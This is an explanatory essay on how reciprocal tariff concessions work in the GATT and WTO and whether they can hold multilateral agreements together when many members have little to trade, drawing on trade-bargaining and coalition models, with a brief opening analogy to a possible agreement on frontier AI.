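# Whether reciprocal concessions can sustain multilateral agreements when many members have little to trade

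## How the exchange of concessions works in the GATT and WTO

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) is a treaty that 23 governments negotiated in 1947 to lower tariffs, the taxes that states charge on imports. The World Trade Organization (WTO) succeeded it in 1995. Under both, each state opens its market in exchange for others opening theirs. This exchange may not be enough to hold an agreement together when many members have little to offer that others want. An agreement on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) could face the same problem, because a few states would hold most of the capability from the start.

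In trade talks, a concession is a commitment that a state would not make alone but makes in exchange for another state's. Reciprocity is the expectation that a state gives and receives concessions of roughly equal value. In the preamble to GATT's *The Text of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (1986), the founding governments declared that they wanted "reciprocal and mutually advantageous arrangements", but they did not oblige anyone to make a particular exchange. When members added an article on tariff talks in the 1950s, the drafting group noted that each government kept the right not to take part in such talks, according to *Article XXVIII bis Tariff Negotiations*, a chapter in the WTO's guide to how members have applied the treaty.

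### Why governments treat an opening as a cost

Standard theory holds that a small economy gains by dropping its tariffs even if other countries keep theirs, since its consumers then pay less, so it seems odd to call a tariff cut a concession. Kenji Takamiya, an economist at the Asian Development Bank, makes this point in Development Asia's *Back to Basics* and explains that few governments act on it because the domestic firms that compete with imports lose, and they resist.

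Reciprocity changes who turns up to lobby. A minister who cuts the duty on shoes and gets nothing for it faces angry shoemakers. If the same cut buys a lower duty abroad on machinery, the machinery exporters now have a reason to fight for the deal. Bown (2009), in *The WTO and GATT*, describes the early negotiators making exactly this political trade, with new markets for exporters set against losses to import-competing industries. (Large economies have a further reason to hold out, because their tariffs can push down the world price of what they import.)

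The same logic can lead a government to delay a cut in trade barriers that would help its own economy. Arthur Dunkel, then head of the GATT, complained in a 1984 lecture that it made no economic sense for governments to answer foreign barriers with their own. In *Reciprocity in international relations* (1986), the political scientist Robert Keohane quotes Dunkel's explanation of why they do it anyway, which is that delaying a cut may be worthwhile if it induces others to make their own cuts sooner.

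### One tariff negotiation, step by step

GATT members bargained in "rounds", conferences that lasted months or years. The Dillon Round of 1960–61, with 26 countries, is a useful example because the WTO guide sets out its stages. The bicycle example below is invented to illustrate the actual rules.

Suppose country A imports bicycles worth $60 million a year from B, $25 million from C and $15 million from D. B is the principal supplier, meaning the largest exporter of bicycles to A. Each delegation begins by handing request lists to the countries it wants to deal with, and B's list to A includes bicycles. Under the principal supplier rule, countries ask for concessions on products for which they are the principal suppliers, alone or together. D may still ask for a concession on bicycles, but if B is not taking part in the round, A can cite the rule and decline.

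Every delegation next submits a consolidated list of offers. Countries A and B then meet repeatedly, adjust their offers, and settle when each thinks the exchange is balanced. For example, A might cut its bicycle duty from 20 to 10 per cent in return for B cutting its duty on A's woollen cloth.

There is no official scale for deciding whether these two cuts are equal. During the 1954–55 review of the treaty, Brazil proposed rules for measuring concessions, but the working party preferred to leave governments "complete freedom" to use any method they liked. A committee turned down a similar proposal in 1959. Two cuts therefore count as equal if both delegations agree to them, and a weak bargainer has no outside standard to appeal to.

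A now writes the 10 per cent into its schedule, the list of commitments annexed to the treaty. Under Article II, A may not charge an ordinary customs duty above that figure on the products of other members. This legal ceiling is called a binding, and it may be well above the rate a state actually charges. India's bound duties average 50.8 per cent, while the duties it applied in 2024 averaged 16.2 per cent, according to Development Asia. A government with such a large gap can lower its bindings considerably without reducing the duties importers pay.

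Finally, the most-favoured-nation (MFN) rule in Article I extends the tariff cut to all members. A member that gives an advantage to one country's product must give it "immediately and unconditionally" to the like product of every other member. *Most-Favoured-Nation Treatment Principle*, a guide from Japan's trade ministry (METI), gives the example of a member that agrees with one country to charge a 5 per cent tariff on a product. All members then get that rate, even if the country that negotiated it is not in the WTO.

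So C and D also sell bicycles into A at the 10 per cent tariff without making any concessions of their own, which is known as free riding. The principal supplier rule limits the problem, because A has at least obtained a concession from the country that gets 60 per cent of the benefit. Under the Dillon Round rules, governments also had to take account of the "indirect benefits" they received from other countries' deals, so A could go back to C and D and ask for concessions.

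D does fairly well out of bicycles, but nobody with a large market is asking A to cut the duty on the goods that D sells and B does not. Bown finds this pattern in the GATT's first five rounds. Most developing countries were neither principal suppliers nor major markets, so the large traders asked little of them and made few cuts that mattered to them. In theory, small suppliers could get around this by acting together. A GATT secretariat note of 1961 explained that several of them could jointly count as the principal supplier and match the concession with a joint offer.

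From the Kennedy Round of 1964–67, the main participants relied more on formulas, starting from a working figure of an across-the-board cut of 50 per cent in industrial tariffs. This should have helped countries in D's position, but governments won exemptions for their "sensitive" products. Bown judges that the remaining protection probably looks much like what item-by-item bargaining would have produced. Bargaining by requests and offers also continued, and WTO members used it for services in the Doha Round, which began in 2001.

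This procedure puts a country with low duties at a disadvantage because it has little or nothing left to cut. The second paragraph of Article XXVIII bis, which covers tariff talks, tries to address this. It provides that a promise not to raise a low duty, or not to introduce one where goods enter free, shall "in principle" count as equal in value to the reduction of a high duty. Low-tariff countries sought firmer principles in 1955, but according to the WTO guide they met with "considerable sympathy" and obtained no general commitment. Since each government decides for itself what a concession is worth, a low-tariff state can cite the clause in negotiations, but its partner doesn't have to offer anything in return.

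### Between specific and diffuse reciprocity

The usual terms for describing reciprocity come from Keohane's *Reciprocity in international relations* (International Organization, 1986). In the abstract, he defines specific reciprocity as an exchange of items of equivalent value between specified partners. In diffuse reciprocity, the equivalence is looser, a state's partner is in effect a group, and norms of obligation matter more. He adds in a footnote that under diffuse reciprocity, a state's cooperation depends on whether the group as a whole continues to function, regardless of what any one partner does.

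GATT practice seems to be only partly a case of diffuse reciprocity. Takamiya classifies it as diffuse because the balancing is loose and the MFN rule stops members from matching each partner's tariff. But A and B bargained with each other over named products, and each could have walked away. The MFN rule then extended the benefits of their deal to the other members. Keohane himself regards trade institutions as attempts to capture some of the benefits of both specific and diffuse reciprocity while guarding against the weaknesses of each, which fits the bicycle case better.

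Strict pairwise balance would have blocked many deals. For example, state A may want something from B, B from C, and C from A, with none able to offer anything in return to the state it wants something from. No pair can trade, but all three can gain if they settle at the same time and count the benefits they receive indirectly. Bagwell, Staiger and Yurukoglu (2015), in *Multilateral Trade Bargaining*, looked for this behaviour in declassified records of the Torquay Round of 1950–51, where talks between the United States and Britain collapsed midway. Other countries then withdrew some of their offers to the United States, while American negotiators became more likely to make those countries new offers on the goods they had been discussing with Britain. The other countries appear to have been counting on concessions from a negotiation in which they took no part.

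This evidence comes from one breakdown in one round, seen through the American bargains. Still, it suggests that even when governments accepted indirect benefits in return for their concessions, they kept track of those benefits and noticed when they stopped.

### Four jobs that reciprocity does

Reciprocity has four tasks in the GATT and WTO, and a state may be badly placed for one but adequately placed for another.

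Concessions can bring states into the agreement. Under the MFN rule, a newcomer receives the tariff cuts that members have already exchanged, which Bown counts among the most important reasons to join. Existing members can ask for concessions in return. Article XXXIII of the GATT lets them admit a government by a two-thirds majority "on terms to be agreed", and Article XXXV lets an existing member or the newcomer refuse to apply the agreement to the other if the two have never held tariff talks. A state with a tiny market can find the existing tariff cuts very attractive, and members lose little by letting it in.

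Deepening commitments is harder, because a further round needs new concessions that are worth something to other members. Article XXVIII bis states that the success of a round would generally depend on the participation of all members "which conduct a substantial proportion of their external trade with one another". This implies that a round could succeed without the other members.

Reciprocity also deters breaches. No world government fines a state that breaks its tariff bindings. Bagwell and Staiger (2016), in *The Design of Trade Agreements*, treat the GATT as a bargain among governments that each keep control of their own policies, so the agreement "must be self-enforcing". A government keeps its duties down partly because its partners would otherwise raise theirs, and this threat is weaker when the partners' markets are smaller.

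Finally, members can rebalance their concessions when one of them wants to take a concession back lawfully. If A regrets the bicycle deal, Article XXVIII lets it renegotiate, ordinarily at three-year intervals. A must negotiate with B, which is both its original bargaining partner and the principal supplier, and may offer duty cuts on other goods as compensation. It must consult C and D only if the membership decides that they have a "substantial interest" in the trade. If the talks fail, A may raise the duty anyway. B and any supplier with a recognised substantial interest then have six months to withdraw "substantially equivalent concessions" of their own.

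Bown calls reciprocity a rule of thumb when governments negotiate a cut and a formal rule when they undo one, as this provision allows. The word "equivalent" also limits the response, so A can withdraw a commitment knowing how much it could lose in return, and the rest of the agreement survives. The provision may be worth very little to D, because D needs the membership to recognise its interest first and then needs a concession to withdraw that A would miss.

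### Three ways of having little to trade

"Little to trade" can describe three quite different predicaments, and the remedy for one may do nothing for another.

A member with a very small market has little to offer in exchange for concessions. Tonga, a WTO member, has about 100,000 inhabitants. If it abolished all its duties, hardly any exporter in Europe or the United States would notice a difference in earnings, so no foreign government has much reason to offer concessions in return. A Tongan threat to raise duties would not worry other governments either. Later rules that require less of developing members excuse such a state from reciprocating, but they do not enlarge its market.

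Hong Kong and Singapore import on a large scale, but both already charge an average MFN duty of zero by choice, as Development Asia notes. They have nothing else at the border that a tariff negotiator would want changed. They can still promise to keep their duties at zero, and the low-duty clause in Article XXVIII bis exists for this situation. However, a partner who expects them to do so anyway will offer little in return. Unlike Tonga, they have markets that others would be sorry to lose, so they keep some power to deter.

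A remaining problem is that a country may have concessions others want but find no tariff cut worth accepting in return. A country that exports only raw coffee beans, for example, gains nothing soon from a lower duty on roasted coffee, because it has no roasting industry. Article XXXVI of the GATT recognizes that many poorer members depend on "a limited range of primary products", and Article XXXVII asks rich members to give priority to removing duties that discriminate unreasonably between the raw and processed forms of a product. Removing those duties helps only after somebody has built a processing plant. A side payment, such as money or technology, might help where a tariff cut cannot. Article XXXVI goes a short way in that direction by calling on members to work with the international lending agencies.

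## What formal models of tariff bargaining imply for members that offer little

Under the MFN rule, a state with little to trade receives every tariff cut that the large traders exchange, even if it makes none itself. Developing countries counted on benefiting this way for decades, because special and differential treatment (rules that ask less of developing members or grant them more) excused them from making cuts of their own. Bagwell and Staiger (2013), in *Can the Doha Round Be a Development Round?*, argue that they were mostly mistaken to expect such gains. In their small model, a country that keeps its own tariff faces a lower duty abroad but sells no more there.

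### Why a large importer sets its tariff too high

Suppose a country imports a million bicycles a year at $100 each, and its government puts a $10 duty on each. If the country is a large customer, foreign makers would lose too many sales by passing on the whole duty. Say they cut their price to $96. Local buyers now pay $106, and imports fall to 900,000.

The government collects $9 million. Local buyers pay $5.4 million of that, which stays inside the country, and foreign makers in effect pay the other $3.6 million. The country loses about $0.3 million because its people go without some bicycles or make them at home at a higher cost. On balance it gains about $3.3 million, while the exporting country loses about $3.8 million. Economists call this an improvement in the importer's terms of trade, the price of its exports relative to the price of its imports.

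If the exporting country does the same to some other good, with the same figures, each country gains $3.3 million from its own duty and loses $3.8 million to the other's, so both are $0.5 million worse off. Neither will drop its duty alone, because that would turn a loss of $0.5 million into a loss of $3.8 million. This is a prisoners' dilemma, in which each party's best choice for itself leaves both worse off, and a treaty that lowers both duties can solve it. The figures are invented, but the reasoning goes back to Robert Torrens and John Stuart Mill in 1844.

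Bagwell and Staiger (2001), in *Reciprocity, non-discrimination and preferential agreements in the multilateral trading system*, address the objection that real governments set tariffs to please industries at home and hardly think about squeezing foreigners. They accept the premise and let the governments in their model give extra weight to industry profits. Such a government wants a higher tariff than one that cares only about national income, but it can set that tariff without negotiating. It needs a treaty only because part of the cost of each country's tariff falls on people abroad, whom the government setting the tariff has no reason to consider. If governments ignored their effect on world prices, they would choose what Bagwell and Staiger call politically optimal tariffs. These could still protect an industry at the expense of the country's own citizens, but no further change could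 benefit both sides.

Ministers talk about market access and rarely about the terms of trade. In *The Design of Trade Agreements*, Bagwell and Staiger argue that the two are equivalent, since a tariff that lowers the exporter's price also lowers the exporter's sales. They also cite a report that GATT commissioned in 1958 from a panel including the economist Gottfried Haberler. The panel explained that support for wheat farmers in Europe or North America lowered the world price, which helped importers such as India and hurt exporters such as Australia. This suggests that people around the early GATT had terms-of-trade effects in mind, although Bagwell and Staiger admit that the panel never claimed these effects led governments to protect too much.

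The tariffs themselves provide better evidence. Broda, Limão and Weinstein, whose 2008 study Bagwell and Staiger cite, found that governments acting alone set higher tariffs where they had more power to shift costs abroad. Bagwell and Staiger found that the tariff cuts of 16 countries that joined the WTO after 1995 followed the pattern the theory implies. By one estimate, exporters bore about five times as much of the cost of trade as importers in the early 1990s, but this is weaker support because it covers trade costs in general, not just tariffs.

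### Why reciprocal cuts leave the world price unchanged

In the model, a country's tariff bargain is reciprocal if it adds equal value to the country's imports and exports, both measured at the world price from before the deal.

Take country A, which exports cloth and imports machines. Let X be the amount of cloth it exports, M the number of machines it imports, and p the world price of a unit of cloth, measured in machines. A 0 marks the situation before the bargain and a 1 the situation after it. Reciprocity then requires:

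M₁ − M₀ = p₀ × (X₁ − X₀)

The model also assumes that trade balances, so that A pays for its machines with its cloth, both before and after:

M₀ = p₀ × X₀ and M₁ = p₁ × X₁

Putting these values into the left side of the reciprocity condition gives:

p₁X₁ − p₀X₀ = p₀X₁ − p₀X₀

The term p₀X₀ cancels, which leaves (p₁ − p₀) × X₁ = 0. Since A still exports some cloth, X₁ is above zero, so p₁ must equal p₀ and the world price does not change.

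Reciprocity lets governments escape the prisoners' dilemma over tariffs. Each government kept its tariff high because cutting it alone would have worsened its terms of trade. If its partner's cut cancels that effect, both get what they wanted, which is more trade at the old price.

Bagwell and Staiger show that a rate that applies to all members has to be one unit of new exports for each unit of new imports. One country's exports are another's imports, so world exports and world imports must grow by the same amount. Negotiators could offer poor countries a better rate, say two units of exports for each unit of imports, but other members would then get a worse one.

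### What happens to the country that keeps its tariff

With a third country added to the model, Home imports cloth from A and B and pays for it with machines. A and B don't trade with each other. At a world price of 1, Home imports 100 units of cloth, 60 from A and 40 from B, and ships 60 machines to A and 40 to B.

Home and A agree to cut their tariffs reciprocally. Under the MFN rule, Home's cut also applies to B's cloth, though B does not change its own tariff. Home's cloth imports rise to 130. A's cloth exports and machine imports each rise by 30, to 90, so the exchange is reciprocal and the price stays at 1. B's exports stay at 40.

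B gets nothing because its exporters face the same world price as before, and its unchanged tariff keeps prices inside B the same. Nobody in B has a reason to produce, consume or trade a different amount. Home wants 30 more units of cloth, and A supplies them all. A's lower duty on machines made them cheaper there relative to cloth, so A's consumers bought more machines and less cloth, and its workers and capital moved from making machines to making cloth. A therefore had more cloth to sell at the old price.

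The outcome would differ if only one of them had cut. The last two rows of this table assume that when the world price rises by 10 per cent, exporters supply about 15 per cent more cloth and Home buys about 12 per cent less.

| Who cuts tariffs | World price of cloth | Home's imports | A's exports | B's exports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.00 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Home and A, reciprocally | 1.00 | 130 | 90 | 40 |
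| Home alone | 1.10 | 115 | 69 | 46 |
| A alone | 0.91 | 113 | 78 | 35 |

If Home alone cuts its tariff, it wants 130 units at the old price but A and B offer only 100, so the price rises. B then sells six more units and earns more on each one. This is the free ride that developing countries were hoping for, and it depends on Home cutting its tariff without getting a concession in return. If A alone cuts its tariff, its extra cloth pushes the price down and B loses sales. In a reciprocal bargain, the two effects cancel.

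Bagwell and Staiger sum this up as "what you get is what you give". If B had also lowered its duty enough to buy 20 more machines, and Home had cut its own duty slightly further to buy 20 more units of cloth, B's exports would have risen to 60 at the same price.

### Where the result could fail

The no-gain result is exact only under the model's conditions, some of which are demanding. The most important seems to be that A and B sell the same good and buy the same good. Later in the same chapter, Bagwell and Staiger describe a case in which the European Union and the United States sell each other different farm goods. Brazil exports both goods, one to the EU, where it competes with American farmers, and the other to the United States, where it competes with European farmers. In this case, when the EU and the United States lower the barriers between them, Brazil's export prices rise and it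 gains without conceding anything.

The two examples differ in how a tariff cut affects the exports of the country making it. In the cloth example, A's cut moves resources into the good that B sells. In the farm example, the two markets are separate, so a lower American duty on one crop doesn't expand American exports of the other. Real economies are somewhere in between. If A responds to a tariff bargain by exporting more cars, a cloth exporter such as B could meet some of the new demand for cloth.

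Bagwell and Staiger cite several studies in which countries' own tariffs held back their exports. In South Africa, for instance, a 1 per cent rise in tariffs lowered export volumes by 0.31 per cent in the long run. Another study found that countries' own tariff cuts explained more of the change in their shares of the US market than American cuts did, especially for poorer countries. These findings support the mechanism in general, but they don't show that a country's rivals take up all the new demand for the particular products it sells.

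The concessions also have to balance. Governments in the GATT had no official scale for measuring concessions, so actual exchanges could easily have been unequal. If Home gave too much, B would get a little of what it gets when Home cuts its tariffs alone. Studies of the Uruguay Round (1986–94) suggest that governments did aim for balance, though Bagwell and Staiger want more evidence to settle the matter. The requirement that each country's trade balances is easier to relax, because the result still holds with a trade deficit as long as the tariff changes don't alter its size.

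The argument also doesn't depend on smoothly working markets, which many poor countries lack. Even if A's factories couldn't change what they make, its consumers would still switch from cloth to the cheaper machines, freeing some cloth for export.

The MFN rule works in B's favour. If Home had lowered its duty on A's cloth only, A's exporters would have had an advantage over B's in Home's market, and B could have lost sales. Bagwell and Staiger show that a government's tariffs affect outsiders through a single world price only if they treat all suppliers alike. When they do, and the bargain is reciprocal, the outsider neither gains nor loses. This protects small exporters, because the large traders could otherwise make a deal that excluded them.

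This protection may weaken if the large traders become rivals. In the standard model, each government cares about its own country's results. *Geopolitics and the World Trading System* (Mattoo, Ruta and Staiger, 2024) adds a neutral third country and two governments that also want to do better than each other. The rivals set higher tariffs when they act alone, but they can still gain by cooperating unless they care only about beating each other. Rivalry changes what each could get without a deal, so the existing agreement no longer reflects their bargaining strength. To adjust it, they must either let existing tariff cuts unravel and start again, or depart from reciprocity and the MFN rule. Under MFN tariffs, they can't shift gains between themselves without also affecting the neutral country. Mattoo and colleagues therefore suggest an orderly departure from both rules that affects outsiders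 as little as possible. A neutral country with nothing to bargain with would have to trust the rivals to manage this.

### Newcomers who arrive after the others have bargained

B has reason to negotiate because free riding brings it so little, but its offer may come too late. Suppose that Home wants only 130 units of cloth at a price of 1. If B now offers to buy 20 more machines in return for Home buying 20 more units of cloth, Home will refuse, because it has already made the tariff cuts it wanted in its deal with A.

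Bagwell and Staiger call this the "latecomers" problem. Rich countries bargained with each other for fifty years, and their duties on most manufactures are now low. Industrial countries cut their tariffs on industrial goods by an average of 38 per cent in the Kennedy Round, 33 per cent in the Tokyo Round and 38 per cent in the Uruguay Round. Together, cuts of this size would reduce a 40 per cent duty to about 10 per cent, though this is only a rough guide because the Kennedy figure covers fewer countries than the other two. A rich country may therefore have few cuts left to offer a newcomer, and it may already be as open as its government wants. Bagwell and Staiger call this reluctance to open further "globalization fatigue".

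The problem is nearly as old as the GATT. Eric Wyndham White, the senior secretariat official at the Torquay Round of 1950–51, reported that several European countries with low tariffs felt they had come at a disadvantage. They had bound many of their duties in 1947 and 1949 and had little left to exchange for cuts by high-tariff countries. The high-tariff countries refused to make "unilateral and unrequited concessions". Many delegations felt they "had largely exhausted their bargaining power".

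In theory, Home and A could make room for B by partly undoing their own deal. They would raise their tariffs on each other until A's exports fell back to 70, and Home could then import 60 from B. If they did this reciprocally, the world price would again not change. Bagwell and Staiger admit that this sounds extreme and offer it mainly as a teaching device, since reopening old bargains could cause others to unravel.

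They see cutting farm subsidies as a more practical route. A country that stops subsidising its exports will export less and, in the end, import less, much as if it had raised its tariffs. Subsidy cuts would thus give rich, low-tariff countries something to offer while limiting how far they have to open their markets. The cuts would appeal most to large farm exporters such as Brazil and less to China or India. All the parties would also have to settle together, because the package can't be split into separate deals that each benefit both sides.

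Bagwell and Staiger suggest that the latecomers problem could account for the deadlock in the Doha Round, but they call this part of their argument more speculative. A rival explanation is the number of negotiators. The economist Peter Neary noticed that earlier rounds had taken longer as more countries took part, and he predicted, not too seriously, that Doha would finish in May 2010. It didn't, which is evidence that the number of negotiators isn't the full explanation, but it doesn't show what else delayed the round.

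Bagwell and Staiger advise developing countries to negotiate reciprocally "in markets where they are large", meaning markets for products they buy a lot of. A mid-sized economy that is one of the world's main customers for irrigation pumps can push down what foreign pump makers earn, so those makers will press their own government to offer concessions in return for a lower duty. Broda, Limão and Weinstein found that even countries that look small are large in some markets, which makes the advice more practical than it first appears. A country new to reciprocal bargaining could then ask for cuts on goods such as clothing, footwear and some farm products, where rich countries' tariffs came down least. Bagwell and Staiger are taking up an argument the economist J. Michael Finger made in 1979, that developing countries had lost their say over which duties fell because they made no offers.

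Concessions on subjects other than tariffs may work less well. In the Uruguay Round, rich countries opened their textile markets partly in return for developing countries' acceptance of rules on intellectual property. Exchanging a concession on one subject for a concession on another is called issue linkage. It got developing countries a deal, but Bagwell and Staiger doubt that such commitments stimulate a country's own exports as a tariff cut would.

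Robert Anderson, who led the WTO secretariat's work on government procurement, commented on the chapter in a personal capacity. In *Comment on "Can the Doha Round Be a Development Round?"*, Anderson (2013) called it a case that "urgently needs to be heard". He also described the belief that many developing countries have gained nothing from the WTO as "eminently debatable". That belief is the puzzle the model is meant to solve.

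Anderson proposed a middle way, taken from the revised Agreement on Government Procurement. This plurilateral agreement, which only some WTO members have joined, opens public contracts to foreign bidders. A developing country that joins can ask for easier terms, such as a price preference for its own firms or a delay in applying a particular obligation. The delay can last up to five years for the poorest countries and three for other developing countries. The country has to negotiate these terms and justify them by its needs, and they expire. Meanwhile, the other members may limit what they open to the newcomer to keep the exchange balanced.

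This preserves reciprocity, but only among a selected group. When Anderson wrote, the agreement covered 42 WTO members, 27 of them EU states, and nearly all the rest were rich economies. A country with no public contracts that foreigners want can stay out, and the procurement model offers no solution for such a country.

### A country too small to move any price

Bagwell and Staiger's advice doesn't apply to a country that isn't large in any market. Suppose Tonga puts a duty on bicycles. Foreign makers won't lower their price to keep so few sales, so Tongans pay the whole duty. Because none of the cost falls on foreigners, whatever tariff Tonga's government chooses for its own reasons is already efficient from the world's point of view.

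On this theory, Tonga has nothing to concede. Bagwell and Staiger write in a footnote that a truly small country "should not be expected to offer tariff concessions". They add that this holds for rich and poor countries alike and so can't justify special treatment for developing countries as a class. But the same reasoning implies that Tonga has no motive to sign. It isn't in a prisoners' dilemma, it gains nothing from other countries' reciprocal bargains, and if lower duties would help it, it can lower them without an agreement.

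Yet Tonga and many other small states did join, so something must be missing from this account. They probably joined in part because a newcomer receives the tariff cuts members have already exchanged. The model omits this benefit because B enjoys equal treatment from the start.

Giovanni Maggi and Andrés Rodríguez-Clare offer a rival theory based on domestic politics. In papers published in 1998 and 2007, they argue that a government may sign a trade agreement to commit itself to resisting domestic lobbies. If investors expect the government to protect shoemaking whenever shoemakers ask, they will build too many shoe factories. Once the factories exist, their owners lobby hard, and the government gives in. It receives some political support in return, but perhaps not enough to make up for the waste. If so, it would have done better if everyone had known from the start that it couldn't raise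 the duty on shoes, and a treaty can make a promise not to raise it believable.

This commitment theory gives even the smallest country a reason to join, because the benefit doesn't depend on whether foreigners care about its market. The 2007 paper combines it with the terms-of-trade theory. But Bagwell and Staiger objected in 2001 that nobody had yet shown how the commitment theory accounts for the GATT's use of reciprocity and the MFN rule. A government that wants to restrain itself has no obvious need for its partners to cut their tariffs at the same time.

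A small country's promise may also be hard to enforce. WTO members enforce the rules by bringing complaints, and a foreign government has little reason to complain about a duty that costs its exporters almost nothing. In *The Design of Trade Agreements*, Bagwell and Staiger conclude that a small player can often expect to break its obligations "with impunity". If shoemakers in such a country know this, the treaty doesn't restrain their lobbying much. And a government whose bindings are far above the duties it charges, as India's are, can give in to lobbying and raise those duties considerably without breaking its obligations.

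### Unequal partners and the case for cash

Countries between the large traders and Tonga can move some prices, but much less than their partners can. Reciprocity helps them in one respect, because it fixes the price and leaves only the volume of trade to settle, so a powerful country can't use the talks to extract a better price from a weak one. Under the renegotiation rules, a government can also withdraw from trade it doesn't want at that price. Bagwell and Staiger suggest that without such limits weaker countries might refuse to negotiate for fear of exploitation.

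Reciprocity preserves the price that existed when the talks began, which is a drawback if a large country's tariffs had already pushed that price in its own favour. Its weaker partner continues to get a poor return on its exports. The weaker partner then wants less trade, and since nobody can make it accept more, the talks stop before the two sides have made all the available gains. Bagwell and Staiger find that this shortfall grows as the parties become more unequal. A sufficiently large country may even prefer a tariff war to free trade, because it gains so much from its own tariffs.

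Money could help with both difficulties. A country that would rather keep its tariffs might accept payment for lowering them, and a poor country could receive its share of the gains as a transfer instead of through trade policy. In 1958, the Haberler panel recommended direct financial aid to poorer countries on similar grounds.

However, Bagwell and Staiger warn that if cash payments were allowed, a powerful government could demand money in place of the better price that reciprocity denies it, and weak countries would lose the protection that drew them into the talks. They also cite Bård Harstad's finding that side payments can lengthen delays when each party hides how much it wants a deal. They describe the role of cash in trade agreements as understudied.

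## Models and experiments on cooperation among unequal parties

In a tariff bargain, each partner can keep its market closed until the other opens. States have no such leverage over a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they helped supply it. For instance, a country that cuts its greenhouse gas emissions slows warming for all countries, including those that cut nothing.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, describe a trade agreement as a set of prisoners' dilemmas, one for each pair of states. If one state cheats, another can raise tariffs on that state alone. Supplying a public good is a single dilemma involving every state, so a state that stops contributing in protest hurts the loyal members as well as the cheat. In their model of trade, where all countries are alike and members drop their tariffs only for each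 other, every country joins the agreement, but far fewer contribute to a public good.

### How many states a self-enforcing agreement can hold

Scott Barrett, an economist at Columbia University, helped develop the standard model of multilateral agreements in the 1990s. In its simplest form, contributing costs a state c and gives every state, including the contributor, a benefit of b. Since c is larger than b, no state contributes alone. States first decide whether to join an agreement. The members then decide together whether to contribute, and outsiders contribute nothing.

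If k members contribute, each ends up with k × b − c, so they will contribute only if k is at least c/b. The stable coalition has the smallest whole number of members that is at least c/b, because that is the only size at which each member knows the others would stop contributing if it left.

Suppose ten states can contribute, with c = 10 and b = 3. Then c/b is 3.33, and the stable coalition has four members.

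| Members | Each member gets | A member that leaves gets | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 − 10 = 2 | 0, because the other three stop | It stays |
| 5 | 15 − 10 = 5 | 12, because the other four continue | It leaves |
| 10 | 30 − 10 = 20 | 27, because the other nine continue | It leaves |

With three members, each would pay 10 to receive 9, so they would give up. A fifth state receives 12 from the other four without paying anything, and joining would cut its net gain to 5.

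If 90 states that can contribute nothing are added, the coalition still has four members, because b and c do not change and each capable state faces the same choice. Barrett and Dannenberg note that with a cost of 5 and a benefit of 2, a self-enforcing agreement has three members whether there are three countries or many more.

The 90 states do increase the loss when only four states contribute instead of ten. Among the ten capable states alone, four contributors produce a total net gain of 80, while ten would produce 200. When all 100 states benefit, the totals are 1,160 and 2,900. Coalition members have no reason to take the difference into account, since nearly all of it would go to others.

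In principle, the 90 could pay for more contributions. If all ten capable states contributed, each would need a little over 7 in compensation to stay, or just over 70 in total. Each of the 90 would pay less than 1 and gain 18. But each would prefer the other 89 to pay, so raising the money is another public-goods problem. The scheme also would work only if states with nothing else to contribute had some cash.

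Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, used a linear prisoners' dilemma with many players to test the economist Mancur Olson's conjecture that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation. He confirmed it, but found that what counts as "small" depends on the problem, with the limit ranging from fewer than three countries to at least 200.

In the simple version above, a large coalition is possible but benefits its members little. If b falls to 0.06 while c stays at 10, the agreement needs 167 members before any of them gains, and each then gains 0.02. When each contribution is worth a lot to others, a few members are enough for all of them to gain from cooperating, and everyone else can safely stay out.

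The model's results depend mostly on the assumption that the remaining members always do what suits them best after someone leaves. They can't credibly threaten to stop contributing as a punishment, because they would keep contributing if it still benefited them. The model excludes the possibility that a government might sacrifice something to punish a deserter or might contribute out of principle.

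In *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm tested coalition theory in the laboratory and broadly confirmed its pessimistic predictions. Groups did much better, often coming close to the best possible result, when every player had to take part in negotiating a minimum contribution acceptable to all. So people who can't leave a negotiation may agree on a worthwhile minimum, but governments can leave, as they can leave tariff talks.

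### Whom to admit, and in what order

The coalition model does not specify how an agreement should grow. Adding members may weaken its terms to what the least willing will accept, which political scientists call the trade-off between breadth and depth. *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom 1998) argues that founders can limit this weakening by admitting members one after another according to their preferences, starting with the most committed.

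An invented example shows how the order in which states join could matter. Five states want a common standard for pollution from ships, and their preferred levels on a scale from 0 to 10 are 10, 9, 6, 3 and 2. If all five start together and decide by majority, they settle on 6.

Suppose instead that the first two start alone and set the standard at 9. They then admit the third state, which would rather have 6 but prefers membership at 9 to staying out. The founders can outvote it. A fourth member splits the vote two against two, which isn't enough to change the standard. The fifth would give the less ambitious states a majority, so the founders must either stop at four or first adopt a rule that any change needs four votes out of five.

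The result depends on the voting rules and on what the states want, and it holds only if late entrants value membership enough to accept a standard they dislike. Downs and colleagues checked their argument against the history of the European Union and twenty environmental agreements, and concluded that sequential admission can greatly reduce the trade-off. This evidence supports their account, but the effect of admission order is hard to separate from that of enthusiasm, because states that join early are usually keen and might have cooperated closely in any order.

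This advice sorts states by willingness rather than by what they have to offer. A small state could be the most willing of all and still add nothing to the supply of the public good. Early entry by some states also hurts those left waiting. In Bagwell and Staiger's account of tariff talks, the founders have already exchanged the cuts they wanted by the time latecomers join. An order of entry that protects the depth of an agreement could therefore leave later members with less to bargain for.

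Gilligan (2004) argues that a broader agreement need not be shallower if members may take on different commitments. In the example, each of the five states could bind itself to its own preferred standard, and the state that wants 2 could join without lowering anyone else's standard from 10. Tariff schedules already work this way, since each GATT member has its own list of bindings.

Gilligan also points out that some agreements began with broad membership. The International Monetary Fund opened in 1946 with 39 members, about 89 per cent of the world's market economies. The Montreal Protocol, a treaty to protect the ozone layer, took effect in 1989 with 29 states and the European Community. Though few, these members accounted for 82 per cent of the world's consumption of chlorofluorocarbons, the gases the treaty limited. The Montreal case suggests measuring an agreement's breadth by its members'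 share of the activity rather than by their number.

Separate commitments protect what members have already promised, but they give the least ambitious state no reason to do more, and they don't settle how members make new decisions. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* raises the possibility that a trade-off is absent when states found an organisation and appears later as it grows. It discusses the GATT and WTO partly because they decide by consensus, so a newcomer that has no influence over existing tariff schedules can still block a new agreement.

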